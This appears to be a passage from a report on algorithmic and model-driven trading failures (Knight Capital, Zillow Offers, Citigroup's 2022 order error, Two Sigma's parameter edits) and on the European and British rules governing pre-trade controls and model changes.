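One amendment to the Market Access Rule is pending. It is part of a June 2026 SEC proposal, *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026), to abolish a separate rule that stops trading venues from executing orders at prices worse than the best ones displayed elsewhere. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation NMS Requirements* (2026), describes the amendment as a conforming one, needed because some existing rules refer to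 the one the SEC wants to remove. The SEC had not adopted the proposal by late October, when Gayed (2026), in *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges*, reported that its director of trading expected a decision in the first quarter of 2027.

The rule binds brokers, so a company whose software trades through a broker gets only indirect protection. The broker has to set a threshold for each customer, but it may choose one that reflects how much credit it is willing to extend, which could be far more than the company's own board would want to risk. (Citigroup's trading error of 2022 brought the comparable European and British rules into play.)

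### Which control would have capped the loss

Knight's final positions came to $6.65 billion gross but only about $350 million net, because its short positions offset most of the shares it owned. A $500 million limit on net exposure might therefore never have blocked an order. A useful limit has to apply to gross exposure, because the long and short positions were in different companies and Knight lost $460 million despite the offset.

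If the positions grew steadily and the loss was always about 7% of them, as it was at the end, the effect of an automatic block depends on headroom. Headroom is the amount left under the firm-wide limit after the firm's ordinary positions.

| Headroom under the gross limit | Time until the block | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
| $500 million | 3 minutes 23 seconds | $35 million |
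| $1 billion | 6 minutes 46 seconds | $69 million |
| No block (the actual outcome) | 45 minutes | $460 million |

These estimates are rough, and the true losses might have been smaller because a smaller position would have moved prices less. On these assumptions, even $1 billion of headroom would have prevented about 85% of the loss.

The block also has to count each order as it leaves the firm. Knight's exposure grew by an average of about $148 million a minute, so a limit that relied on trade reports arriving a minute late would have let through about that much more, at a cost of about $10 million. PMON's reports were late that day.

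Other controls could have worked better against this fault. A second technician might have found the missed server and prevented the loss. A check that the child orders never added up to more than the parent order would have stopped Power Peg almost at once, but it would not have stopped the 2011 quotes from test data, which did not come from a customer's order. A kill switch, which cancels a system's open orders and stops it from sending more, would have worked whatever the cause, but somebody has to decide to use it, and Knight was losing about $10 million a minute on average. An automatic limit on losses might have acted late, because heavy buying pushes up the price at which a firm values the shares it has just bought.

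The limit on gross exposure is the only one of these controls that would reliably have capped the loss while nobody knew what was wrong. It is a poor defence against smaller errors, and the $7.5 million loss of 2011 might not have come close to triggering it. A broker that handles a tenth of the market also needs a high limit on a busy day, and blocking the whole firm would leave customers' orders unfilled and the firm's own hedges incomplete.

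Knight could have reduced that cost by blocking only the router. If Knight had connected the 33 Account's $2 million limit to SMARS, the limit would have stopped the orders in about a second at the average pace. But the account also held other positions, so the limit might have stopped orders on ordinary days. Knight would probably have needed a separate account for the router's unmatched trades.

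## Zillow Offers, 2021: buying homes on an algorithm's price forecast

On 2 November 2021 Zillow, an American property website, wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million and announced that it would close Zillow Offers, its home-buying business. Knight Capital lost its money in 45 minutes, but Zillow took months to find out how much it had lost because it was buying houses. Unlike the losses at JPMorgan and Knight, this one involved AI, since Zillow valued homes with a neural network, a model that learns patterns from past data. But people also influenced the prices, and how much of the loss the software caused is still disputed.

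### One house

Until 2018 Zillow earned most of its money from advertising and referral fees, according to Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed*. It then began buying homes for cash, renovating them and reselling them. Sellers got a quick, certain sale, and Zillow's capital stayed in each house until it sold. The chief executive, Rich Barton, set a target of 5,000 homes a month.

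Zillow already published the Zestimate, an estimate of what a home is worth today. Zillow Offers also needed to forecast what the home would sell for three to six months later. On the 2 November earnings call (Zillow, 2021), Barton said the company had used historical data and simulations to test whether it could make such forecasts. The company aimed to keep its average result within 2% of breaking even. He wanted Zillow to act as a market maker, earning a little on each of many trades, rather than bet on house prices.

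Suppose a model forecasts that a house will sell for $400,000 in five months. The firm expects to spend $40,000 on repairs, upkeep, interest and selling costs, and wants a profit of $8,000, or 2% of the sale price, so it offers $352,000. The table shows the result if the house sells for less than the forecast and costs stay the same. The last column assumes the same result on each of 9,680 homes, the number Zillow bought in the third quarter of 2021 (Michigan Public, 2021).

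| Sale price | Shortfall from forecast | Result on one house | Result on 9,680 houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | none | $8,000 profit | $77 million profit |
| $392,000 | 2% | break even | break even |
| $384,000 | 4% | $8,000 loss | $77 million loss |
| $372,000 | 7% | $20,000 loss | $194 million loss |

The firm can lose money even while house prices rise. If it pays a price that assumes a 6% rise and prices go up by only 2%, it has overpaid. Fortune (2021) called that year's rise in home prices a record run.

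### Why the errors did not cancel out

Mistakes about individual houses matter less than the table suggests, because they can partly cancel out. A model may overvalue one house by missing a damp basement and undervalue another by missing its view. If the forecasts have a typical error (standard deviation) of $20,000 and the errors are unrelated, the typical error in the total for 9,680 houses is $20,000 × √9,680, or about $2 million. That is about $200 a house.

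But if every forecast is $20,000 too high because the model overestimates how fast the whole market will rise, the total error is $20,000 × 9,680, or about $194 million. Even a correlation of 0.1 between the errors on any two houses raises the typical error in the total to about $61 million, some 30 times the figure for unrelated errors. Buying more houses therefore helps average out errors about individual houses, such as the condition of a basement, but increases the total error from a wrong market forecast.

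Pricing errors also lead the firm to overpay on average, because owners tend to accept offers that are too high and refuse those that are too low. Barton said that only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked Zillow for an offer ended up selling to it. Suppose an unbiased model makes half of a firm's offers 3% too high and half 3% too low. If owners accept the high ones twice as often, the firm overpays by 1% on average, which would use up nearly half the margin on the example house.

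### The alleged additions to the model's prices

The public account of how Zillow changed its pricing comes from shareholders who sued the company. *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2024) summarises their complaint, but no court has tried the allegations.

The shareholders alleged that by early 2021 Zillow Offers was falling behind its competitors, and that it started "Project Ketchup" to catch up. Previously, Zillow had based its offers on an algorithm and the advice of specialist pricing analysts. Under the project, purchasing managers added "overlays" of up to 7% to the algorithm's prices. Purchases then more than doubled in one quarter.

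According to Law Street Media's account of the court documents, Zillow missed its purchase targets in June 2021 because its algorithms underestimated how fast home prices were rising. If that is right, adding to the model's prices was a reasonable correction, at least at first. Many firms also rely on human adjustment as a safeguard against a model's mistakes. But a blanket overlay, unlike a correction by an analyst who has studied a single house, gives thousands of purchases the same error if the boom slows.

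The alleged overlays were also large compared with the margin. On the example house, a 7% overlay adds about $24,600 to the offer and turns an $8,000 profit into a loss of about $16,600, even if the forecast is exactly right. A risk department would have had good reason to treat such overlays as a material change, one that may alter a system's behaviour or risk and so calls for new testing and approval.

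The complaint also alleged that Zillow gave contractors less work on each house and paid them lower rates. Many contractors then did less work for Zillow or refused new jobs, and unrenovated houses piled up. Each extra month that Zillow held a house added to its costs and gave prices more time to move away from the forecast.

According to the complaint, Zillow's managers told investors that purchases had grown because of strong demand and better pricing models, including a new "neural" version of the Zestimate, and did not mention the overlays. A director who heard only this explanation would have credited the model with growth that managers had obtained by paying more for homes.

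### From purchase to visible loss

On 18 October 2021 Zillow confirmed a press report that it would make no new acquisitions for the rest of the year. It blamed a backlog in renovations and shortages of labour and supplies. On 31 October analysts at KeyBanc, an investment bank, reported that Zillow was asking less for many of its homes than it had paid. The next day Bloomberg reported that Zillow was trying to sell about 7,000 homes to investors for $2.8 billion, and a day later Zillow announced that it would close Zillow Offers.

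Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032, so it made more than three new purchases for each one it could check against an actual sale price. RISMedia (2021), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company held about 9,800 homes and had contracts to buy another 8,200. In its results release, Zillow (2021) attributed the $304 million write-down to homes it had bought that quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. That comes to about $31,000 for each home bought.

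Zillow expected to lose a further $240–265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had agreed to buy but did not yet own. A list of the homes it owned would therefore have left out nearly half of the expected loss on homes. Knight could have stopped its purchases by disconnecting a router, but Zillow expected its stock of homes to keep growing until the end of the year, even though it had stopped making offers, because it had already signed contracts.

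The closure was to cost another $175–230 million, including redundancy payments and cancelled leases. Zillow planned to cut 25% of its workforce, which was about 2,000 jobs if it had roughly 8,000 employees, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported, or about 1,600 if it had just over 6,400, as Michigan Public reported.

Zillow's accounting could also delay the recognition of a loss. At the end of each quarter, the company compared what its homes had cost with their estimated selling price, less the cost of selling them. That estimate is also a forecast, so if a firm uses the same over-optimistic model to buy a house and then to value it, the comparison will not show the loss. The example house would appear likely to make an $8,000 profit until it sold at a $20,000 loss. JPMorgan's portfolio also looked better than it was because the people who ran it chose the marks, but at Zillow the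 loss could stay hidden without anyone being dishonest.

A better check is to group homes by month of purchase and compare each forecast with the eventual sale price or, before the sale, with the asking price and any bids. KeyBanc similarly compared asking prices with purchase prices. Zillow's lawyers later argued that KeyBanc's report contained only already public information. If so, Zillow's own staff could have made the comparison at least as early.

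An earlier sign of forecast error was the unexpectedly large profit Zillow made in the second quarter of 2021, which averaged 5.76% on the homes it sold, nearly three times the top of its target range. By November it expected an average loss of 5–7% in the fourth quarter. Barton acknowledged that the forecasts had been wrong in both directions, by much more than the firm's modelling had allowed for. Managers have less reason to ask for an investigation of an unexpected profit than of a loss, but a profit of that size deserves the same investigation, as does any sign of drift (when a live system's behaviour gradually departs from what the firm tested).

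It is unclear when Zillow's internal figures first showed that it was overpaying. Managers must have known by the time they calculated the third-quarter write-down. The shareholders alleged that managers had known well before then about the overlays and the risk these created.

### How the lawsuit ended

The shareholders sued in November 2021, after Zillow's share price fell 32% in two days. In December 2022 Judge Thomas Zilly let the case proceed on all but one of the disputed statements. At that stage an American judge decides only whether the allegations are plausible. In August 2024 he allowed the shareholders to sue as a group, and an appeals court upheld that decision in September 2025. The appeals court wrote that Zillow's earlier statements "may have obscured how Zillow's pricing model misfired", as quoted in KSL's *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class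 action*. The court was deciding whether the case could continue as a class action, and made no finding of fraud.

Zillow's lawyers denied fraud throughout, arguing that the company had disclosed the risks of a new business that did not work out. The Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal on 5 October 2026, and on 28 October the company agreed to pay $212.5 million in cash without admitting wrongdoing (Stempel, 2026, *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*). The agreement still needed a judge's approval. Zillow expected insurance to cover about $48 million, and on 4 November it reported a charge of $165 million for the rest (Zillow, 2026).

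The judge had scheduled a trial for September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*. It might have established who approved the overlays and what the internal figures showed. The size of the payment is weak evidence on either question, because companies also settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial.

### The forecast or the growth target

Barton blamed the forecasts, telling investors that Zillow could not predict prices to "a level of accuracy that makes this a safe business to be in" (quoted in Inman, 2021). Ali Wolf, chief economist of the housing research firm Zonda, gave him some support, saying in Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* that the pandemic had broken economists' models. The housing market had briefly frozen and then risen at an unprecedented rate, so tests on earlier data could not have prepared a model for it.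 Zillow's unexpected second-quarter profit also suggests that the company had trouble forecasting prices before the losses began.

This explanation was convenient for management, because blaming an unpredictable market is easier than defending a decision to overpay. To his credit, Barton said it would be naive to expect no more disruptions after the pandemic, and that at a larger scale the business would need too much capital for too little return.

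The shareholders blamed the growth target, which they said had led managers to overrule the algorithm. They pointed out that the 5–7% loss announced in November was about the size of the overlays. But a forecast that was 5–7% too high would have produced much the same loss, so the similarity doesn't show which was the cause.

RISMedia reported that Opendoor, Zillow's competitor, bought 15,181 homes in the same quarter, sold just under 6,000 and carried on. Its survival suggests that market conditions alone did not make every such business fail. But one quarter is weak evidence of how good its forecasts were, and Williams (2025) reported that Opendoor later paid $39 million to settle claims that it had misrepresented its predictive ability.

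Both causes probably contributed. The target made any error more expensive, because a firm that overpays by the same amount on each house loses twice as much if it buys twice as many. The public evidence isn't detailed enough to determine how much each cause contributed.

Zillow itself could have worked out how much of the loss came from the forecast and how much from staff additions if it had kept the model's price, the staff addition, the final offer and the sale price for each home. Suppose managers add 5% to the offer on the example house, raising it from $352,000 to $369,600, and the house sells for $388,000. The firm loses $21,600 instead of earning the planned $8,000, a difference of $29,600. The addition accounts for $17,600 of this and the forecast for $12,000. The firm knows the size of the addition on the day it makes the offer, but has to wait for the sale to learn the forecast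 error. Over 9,680 homes, additions of that size would come to about $170 million, which the firm could have reported to its directors before it sold any of the houses.

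## Citigroup's 2022 order and the European and British rules that apply

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage meant to sell $58 million of European shares but by mistake created an order for $444 billion. Automatic controls blocked more than half of it, but an execution algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed and cancelled the rest. The algorithm worked as Citigroup expected. No AI was involved, but the guidance that European regulators have since issued on such controls also covers trading systems that use AI.

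The details come from two final notices of May 2024, one by the FCA and one by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and the largest investment firms.

### Fourteen minutes on a bank holiday

A client had asked to sell futures on the MSCI World Index, which tracks shares in many countries. The deal would expose Citigroup to a fall in share prices, so the trader planned to hedge by selling shares in the index's European companies, starting with $58 million worth.

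The spreadsheet tool for splitting an index into its component shares wasn't working that morning, so the trader used the order-entry system, PTE, directly. PTE accepted the size of a basket of shares as either a dollar value or a number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field, where each unit was worth about $7,684.

Before continuing, the trader checked one figure, the basket's value at a reference price. PTE should have multiplied the units by the previous day's closing price, but the data feed was down, so PTE used −1 as the price. The field showed −58,000,000, and the trader, who expected 58 million, carried on. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total. A blank field would have been safer than a default price that produced a plausible number.

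At 8:56 a.m. a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 of them came from PTE's hard blocks, which cancel an order and which the trader cannot override. The other 646 came from soft blocks, which only warn, and the trader dismissed them all with one click on "Override soft warnings". One of these, at the bottom of the list, concerned the value of the whole basket but gave no figure because of the missing market data. A final confirmation box did show the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

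| What happened to the basket | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks in PTE | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the execution system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Accepted, then suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The execution algorithm limited the damage because it was designed to spread a sale over the day, in line with the volume that usually trades at each hour. In the first 14 minutes, it sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had accepted. Even so, those sales coincided with a fall of just over 4% in an index of European shares within five minutes.

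At 9:07 the trader opened a separate risk screen, expecting to see a positive exposure of about $1.1 billion from the client's deal. The screen showed a negative exposure of $800 million that was growing fast. The trader went back to PTE, found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 9:10:30. Citigroup lost $48 million.

### The teams that were watching

Two teams monitored Citigroup's electronic trading in real time, and neither warned the trader. The team that normally watched orders from Citigroup's own desks had had an unfilled post for a year. It was on leave that morning, and eight minutes before the order it had handed over to a team that usually watched clients' orders. Within six seconds, the execution system sent 284 alerts to the covering team's monitoring screen, one for each order worth more than $25 million. The screen showed that they all came from the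 same trader. But the staff were answering clients' questions about the falling market, phoning other desks and checking newswires for the cause. After the trader had cancelled the order, a senior manager told them it was Citigroup's own.

The second team used software that filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the first team's stand-ins at 9:31, 20 minutes after the cancellation. Nobody replied, and it followed up four hours later.

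Knight Capital had not assigned anyone to read the emails in which the fault was identified. Citigroup did have two teams responsible for alerts, but one was dealing with something else when the alerts arrived, and most of the alerts did not reach the other team.

### The limit that London did not have

PTE's hard blocks applied separately to the order for each company's shares. Each order could be worth up to $2 billion, so a basket of 349 could in principle pass with a total of almost $700 billion. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the value of the whole basket since May 2013, and by 2022 the limit was $4 billion. Citigroup had never extended this block to the London desk. Both regulators called a block on the whole basket the primary control against an error in basket size, and the FCA found that it would have stopped the entire order.

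Citigroup added the $4 billion block in London 11 days after the event. It also reduced the hard block on each company's shares from $2 billion to $250 million. The lower limit alone would have stopped at least $123 billion of the $196 billion that left PTE, because 291 orders of up to $250 million add up to at most about $73 billion. Since $73 billion is still far too much to let through, the $4 billion limit on the whole basket matters more. But even that limit is about 70 times what the trader meant to sell, so a trader who typed one extra zero would get past it and have to rely on the soft warnings.

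Another control in the execution system suspended sales of a share if its price moved too far from its level when the order arrived. In March 2020 Citigroup raised the threshold from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it again until after the error. On 2 May the control suspended only eight orders. Like JPMorgan's temporary VaR limits, the change had a sensible reason at the time but no end date.

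### Four years of warnings

The PRA's case covers April 2018 to May 2022, and much of it concerns what Citigroup knew before the 2022 error. In August 2020 internal audit examined other equity desks in the United States and Britain, some of which used PTE. It found that managers in the European business did not monitor how often traders overrode soft blocks, and warned that erroneous orders could disrupt the market. Three months later it tested 31 controls on the Delta One desk, where the error happened, and judged only 61% of them effective. That same month a Delta One trader closed a pop-up warning that turned out to be important, and explained that such warnings often appeared because of problems with market data.

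Elsewhere, traders in equity derivatives changed the maximum trade size in their quoting system about 985 times in 14 months, not knowing that each change needed a risk committee's approval. In January 2021 Citigroup switched off a duplicate check in its order router, and a software bug also disabled other checks. Nobody noticed for four months. Then the router sent an exchange over a million orders for a single share, at about 600 a second, and the exchange detected the problem before Citigroup did.

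In Citigroup's favour, the PRA accepted that the firm had fixed a significant majority of the problems raised by its auditors and compliance staff, and that an outside consultant had confirmed some of the progress. But none of the audit findings in the PRA's notice concerns the missing basket limit, so Citigroup could have resolved them all and still sent the order. Citigroup might have found the gap by following a mistaken order from entry to the exchange with the soft warnings overridden, but it only tested each system separately.

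The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA, described the case as the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

### The European rules and the trading they cover

In 2024 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national regulators, worked with them to examine pre-trade controls across the EU, as a follow-up to what it calls the 2022 flash crash in the Nordics. ESMA does not name Citigroup, but the bank's order of 2 May was partly executed in 13 countries, including Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. The regulators found that most investment firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading, but practices varied and were not always robust.

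On 26 February 2026 ESMA (2026) published a non-binding briefing to make supervision more consistent. The legal duties come from MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, and from RTS 6, a more detailed standard on how firms must organise and control algorithmic trading. British firms follow a version of RTS 6.

Trading is algorithmic under MiFID II if a computer sets any feature of an order, such as its price, timing or quantity, with limited or no human intervention. ESMA applies this definition even when a trader approves each order, because the computer has still set the terms. On that reading, RTS 6 applies to an investment firm whose AI agent proposes the price and size of every order for a person to approve. It doesn't apply if a model only points out an opportunity and a trader then decides the terms and places the order without an algorithm.

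RTS 6 applies mainly to investment firms. If an ordinary company trades through a broker's direct connection to an exchange, the broker is responsible for compliance, much as it is under the American Market Access Rule.

### Hard blocks, soft blocks and sliced orders

RTS 6 requires five pre-trade controls. Three limit an order's price, value and volume. The fourth limits the number of messages a firm sends to the market, and the fifth stops a strategy after it has repeated itself a set number of times. ESMA expects firms to enforce these controls with hard blocks, which neither the trader nor the trading desk can override. Traders must not get round a hard block by splitting a blocked order, and firms should involve their risk and compliance functions when changing a block's settings.

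Soft blocks are optional, though ESMA strongly recommends them. They should have lower thresholds, and overriding one should take some effort, such as entering the order's details again. ESMA also wants repeated soft blocks to alert the staff who monitor trading. Citigroup's pop-up would have met neither expectation. But how much retyping helps depends on which field the trader has to fill in. If PTE had asked again for the number of units, the trader might well have typed 58 million again. Asking for the basket's value in dollars and comparing the answer with PTE's own figure would have revealed the mismatch between $58 million and $444 billion.

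Firms usually execute a large order in slices, and a limit that applies only to the slices can miss an error in the whole order. Suppose a firm limits each slice to $1 million and a trader mistakenly orders the sale of $600 million of one company's shares. The algorithm cuts the order into 3,000 slices of $200,000, and every one passes. A limit on only the original order can miss errors in how the slices are sent. At Knight, the customers' orders were valid, but the router kept sending slices after those orders had been filled. ESMA therefore expects limits on both, as well as a running total that stops the slices from exceeding the original order.

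This guidance might not have led Citigroup to add the limit it lacked. Each company's shares formed a separate order, and Citigroup already had a hard block on individual orders. It lacked a limit on the basket as a whole, and ESMA's passage on slicing does not mention baskets. A firm could therefore follow that passage exactly and still have no limit on the total. ESMA does expect pre-trade controls to keep a firm within its overall risk limits, and a careful risk department would conclude from this that baskets need a limit too.

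Limits also become outdated. ESMA asks firms to record data-based reasons for each setting and to revise settings often enough to keep up with the market. Firms should also test the controls before use and after any event that casts doubt on them. Such a review would probably have caught the 15% threshold that Citigroup left in place for two years.

RTS 6 requires both the trader and an independent risk function to monitor trading in real time. ESMA does not count the head of the trading desk as independent, and it considers an IT function to lack the authority to challenge a trader. The team that normally monitored Citigroup's own orders was part of its technology division.

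### Algorithms from outside suppliers

Many firms buy algorithms, but they remain fully responsible for complying with RTS 6, whatever the contract says about who does the work. ESMA expects them to understand the algorithm, have access to the supplier's test records and help set the limits. They must also be able to suspend the algorithm immediately without the supplier's consent.

A buyer may find this hard, especially if the supplier keeps the model's workings secret. ESMA allows a firm to rely on a contractual promise for technical requirements that it cannot otherwise meet. The promise may help the firm recover money after a failure, but the firm learns little from it about how the algorithm will behave in a falling market. The firm can still test the algorithm on its own data and put its own hard blocks between the algorithm and the exchange, since neither requires access to the code.

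### When small changes add up

Firms must retest an algorithm after a material change. ESMA's examples include a new data supplier, a move into another market, a different alert threshold and the retraining of a machine-learning component. After such retraining, ESMA considers it good practice to think about retesting.

When a firm retrains a model often, small recalibrations that are each too minor to need a test can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. ESMA raises this problem twice in the briefing. Suppose a firm retrains a model every week but tests it again only if the typical order size changes by 10% or more. If each retraining makes orders 2% larger, no single change reaches the threshold. After five weeks, orders are 10.4% larger than those the firm approved, and after half a year they are 67% larger.

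The firm can catch this by comparing each new version with the last fully tested one, rather than the previous week's, on the same market data. ESMA doesn't prescribe a method or a threshold. It accepts that testing should be proportionate to the complexity of the trading, so a firm that retrains its model every night has to decide how much testing is enough.

The PRA also does not want a firm's approval process to reward staff for splitting a significant change into smaller ones that receive lighter tests. Recalibrations are harder to police because they can accumulate without anyone intending to avoid a test.

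### The yearly self-assessment

A firm must check its own compliance with RTS 6 every year and write a validation report. The review covers its trading systems, algorithms and strategies, how it approves them, and its plans for keeping the business running if they fail. The risk function prepares the self-assessment, internal audit reviews it if the firm has one, and senior management approves it.

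ESMA wants firms to assess themselves against RTS 6 article by article, stating whether they comply with each one and why. If a firm leaves out one of the five pre-trade controls because it is irrelevant or because another control serves the same purpose, the firm has to justify the omission in its self-assessment. This process is more demanding than Knight's first review, which mostly listed existing controls. But a firm could still answer for every article and overlook a control that RTS 6 does not name, such as a limit on a basket.

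### What the rules ask about AI

Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI, so ESMA applies their general provisions. It asks national regulators to check how firms take AI into account in the yearly self-assessment. It also relies on a rule requiring compliance staff to understand, at least in general terms, how the firm's algorithms work and to stay in continuous contact with the people who know them in detail. ESMA infers that the algorithms should be explainable, and that a firm must be able to explain adequately how AI affects the algorithms' decisions.

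This goes some way beyond the rule. A compliance officer can understand in general how a neural network turns prices into forecasts without being able to explain why it led to a particular order. ESMA does not define an adequate explanation, and experts disagree about how far anyone can explain such models. A firm would be safer if it could at least show what data the model used, what it was meant to do and which limits applied to its orders.

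ESMA's advice is easier to follow where AI only supplies a trading signal to an ordinary algorithm. ESMA expects firms to consider the full range of signals the AI might send when they design their pre-trade controls. For example, if a model's signal has always been between −1 and 1 and the algorithm buys 10,000 shares for each point, the firm should check that its limits still hold when the signal is 50.

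The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, currently adds few requirements for most trading AI, and RTS 6 remains more demanding. ESMA notes that the Act does not treat AI-based algorithmic trading as a high-risk use, although the list of such uses is reviewed every year. A trading system that interacts directly with people may have to meet transparency requirements.

### The FCA's review of ten trading firms

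The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) gives some idea of how firms apply RTS 6. The FCA chose ten large, medium and small principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. It read each firm's latest self-assessment, validation report and supporting documents, then requested data and looked more closely at particular areas, partly through meetings.

Most firms kept a complete inventory of their algorithms. The best inventories described what each algorithm was meant to do, who owned it, who was allowed to run it, where it traded and what limits applied. All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls, and most clearly defined a material change. Some required a senior manager to approve every change, however small, and some checked whether staff had wrongly classed a material change as minor.

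The weaknesses had more to do with people and information. Some firms had not properly defined or documented who was responsible for their pre-trade and post-trade controls. Some compliance staff had a poor understanding of how the controls worked, and in some firms they lacked the technical knowledge to challenge the trading. Some firms that used other companies' algorithms did not understand well how the supplier had developed them, and some boards received no management information about which algorithms their firm had put into use.

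The FCA gives no counts, so "some cases" could mean two firms or five. Ten firms are also a small sample, and the review relied heavily on documents the firms wrote about themselves. But firms have little reason to exaggerate their shortcomings, so the gaps are probably real. The finding that every firm had adequate controls is less certain, because the FCA does not report testing the controls itself.

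### What the PRA asks of boards

Four years before Citigroup's error, the PRA (2018) set out in supervisory statement SS5/18 how it expects the banks and large investment firms it supervises to oversee algorithmic trading. The board or its risk committee should approve the oversight framework. The management body should understand the firm's algorithmic trading and the most important controls on its risks. It should also name a senior manager responsible for this trading, and ensure that traders understand the algorithms they use and have access only to those their job requires.

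Directors need good records for this, but they don't need to read code. Under SS5/18, firms should keep one inventory of algorithms and another of risk controls. The inventory of controls should list each control's owner and current setting, who may change it, whether it blocks orders or only sends alerts, who receives the alerts, and whether it depends on other controls. At Citigroup, an accurate and well-used inventory could have helped with several of the problems. It would have shown the derivatives traders that they needed approval to change their limits, and might have shown the technology staff that switching off one check could disable another. An external review in 2022 found that Citigroup's inventory omitted PTE's volume and price controls.

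An inventory describes the controls but not how people use them. ESMA expects firms to count how often each pre-trade control is triggered, and firms could easily include these counts in a board paper. If traders overrode 4,950 of 5,000 soft warnings last quarter, either the thresholds are too low or the traders have stopped reading the warnings. A director could ask which explanation is right without understanding algorithms.

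## Two Sigma, 2019 to 2023: unapproved changes to live investment models

Two Sigma, a New York firm that invests clients' money using computer models' forecasts, had weak controls over its models' settings. The SEC (2025) found that staff had recognised the weakness by March 2019 but that the firm did not effectively address it until August 2023. In the meantime, according to the SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), one employee secretly altered at least 14 models. The changes cost some clients at least $165 million, while other funds gained much more.

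Two Sigma settled in January 2025 without admitting or denying the findings. No court is known to have ruled on the civil and criminal charges against the former employee, Jian Wu, so the account of his conduct below is an allegation. In their announcements, the authorities describe the models as computer-based and algorithmic but not as AI.

### One number outside the code

Two Sigma's researchers, known as modelers, build models that forecast the prices of shares and other financial instruments, which the firm uses to decide what to buy and sell for its clients. The firm locked the code of its live models but kept some of their parameters, the adjustable numbers the code reads when it runs, in a separate database. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025), staff had warned that many employees had unrestricted access to that database.

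A small invented firm shows why this matters. It has £100 million and two models. Model A is well established. Model B uses new data, but most of what those data reveal is already in A's forecasts, so B's code takes A's forecast out again:

B's forecast = B's raw forecast − k × A's forecast

The database stores the number k. If A forecasts that a share will rise by 1% and B's raw forecast is 1.1%, B's final forecast is 0.1% when k is 1, which is the part that A missed. If somebody changes k to 0, B's final forecast becomes 1.1%, nearly the same as A's.

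The firm divides its money between the models in proportion to their past returns. Model A has earned 6% a year, and model B earned 2% a year in its approved form. Their returns were uncorrelated, each with a standard deviation of 10% a year. After the edit, B makes much the same trades as A and also earns about 6%. Once B's record reflects this, its share of the money doubles from 25% to about 50%.

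| | k = 1, as approved | k = 0, after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Money that follows A | £75 million | £50 million |
| Money that follows B | £25 million | £50 million |
| Expected profit in a year | £5 million | £6 million |
| Standard deviation of that profit | £7.9 million | £10 million |

The code is identical in both columns, so a reviewer who compares the live program with the approved one will find no difference. The positions still reconcile with the custodian's records, and each order may be well within its limits. But the firm meant a quarter of its money to follow an independent strategy, and now nearly all the money follows A. Expected profit has risen by 20% and risk by 26%.

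The real models were no doubt more complicated, but the alleged effect was similar. The SEC says the changes made Wu's models "effectively replicate the forecasts of other Two Sigma models". Two Sigma then traded in amounts, concentrations and frequencies that differed from the strategies it intended for its clients.

### Four years with a known weakness

Two Sigma's employees had identified the problem by March 2019 and understood that it could reduce clients' returns. They also proposed solutions to senior management. The alleged changes began in November 2021, about 32 months later. That would have been enough time even for a slow repair, and the firm could have restricted editing access to the database while it worked on a better system.

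The SEC also found that Two Sigma had no written policies and procedures to deal with the weakness. Without them, acting on a warning depends on someone remembering it. A written record of a known weakness would normally name an owner and a date by which that person must fix it or ask senior management to accept the risk again. Without that date, a warning can stay open indefinitely. Two years without known misuse can also make the risk look small, though in this case that was weak evidence because nobody was likely to notice an edit.

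Accounts differ on whether Two Sigma fixed the weakness in August or October 2023. The SEC summarises its order as finding that the firm "waited until August 2023 to address the issues". August is therefore the better date for the firm's response, although the wording does not establish that the firm finished the work that month. In October, Two Sigma told its investors what had happened.

The reason senior management waited is less clear, but a feud between the two founders, John Overdeck and David Siegel, is a plausible but unproven explanation. They had fallen out over how to organise the firm and who should succeed them. In a March 2023 regulatory filing, Two Sigma disclosed that the tensions were affecting employees' ability to fully implement key research, engineering and business initiatives. Hindustan Times' *A Hedge-Fund Billionaire's Two Bitter Wars* reports that Overdeck led the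 modelers and Siegel's engineers built the systems that carried out the trades. A database of model parameters concerns both groups, since modelers choose the numbers and engineers control access to them, so a dispute between their leaders could easily have delayed a repair. However, the filing came four years after the warnings, and the part that ThinkAdvisor reports doesn't mention the database.

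In the same order, the SEC separately charged Two Sigma with breaking its whistleblower protection rule. The firm's separation agreements required departing employees to state as fact that they had not filed a complaint with any government agency. Someone who had already complained to the SEC would have had to lie, reveal the complaint by refusing to sign, or risk losing the payments that came with the agreement. The SEC did not say that the agreements had silenced anyone who knew about the database. But employees whose internal warnings have gone unanswered for years are among those most likely to need an outside regulator.

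### How colleagues noticed the duplicates

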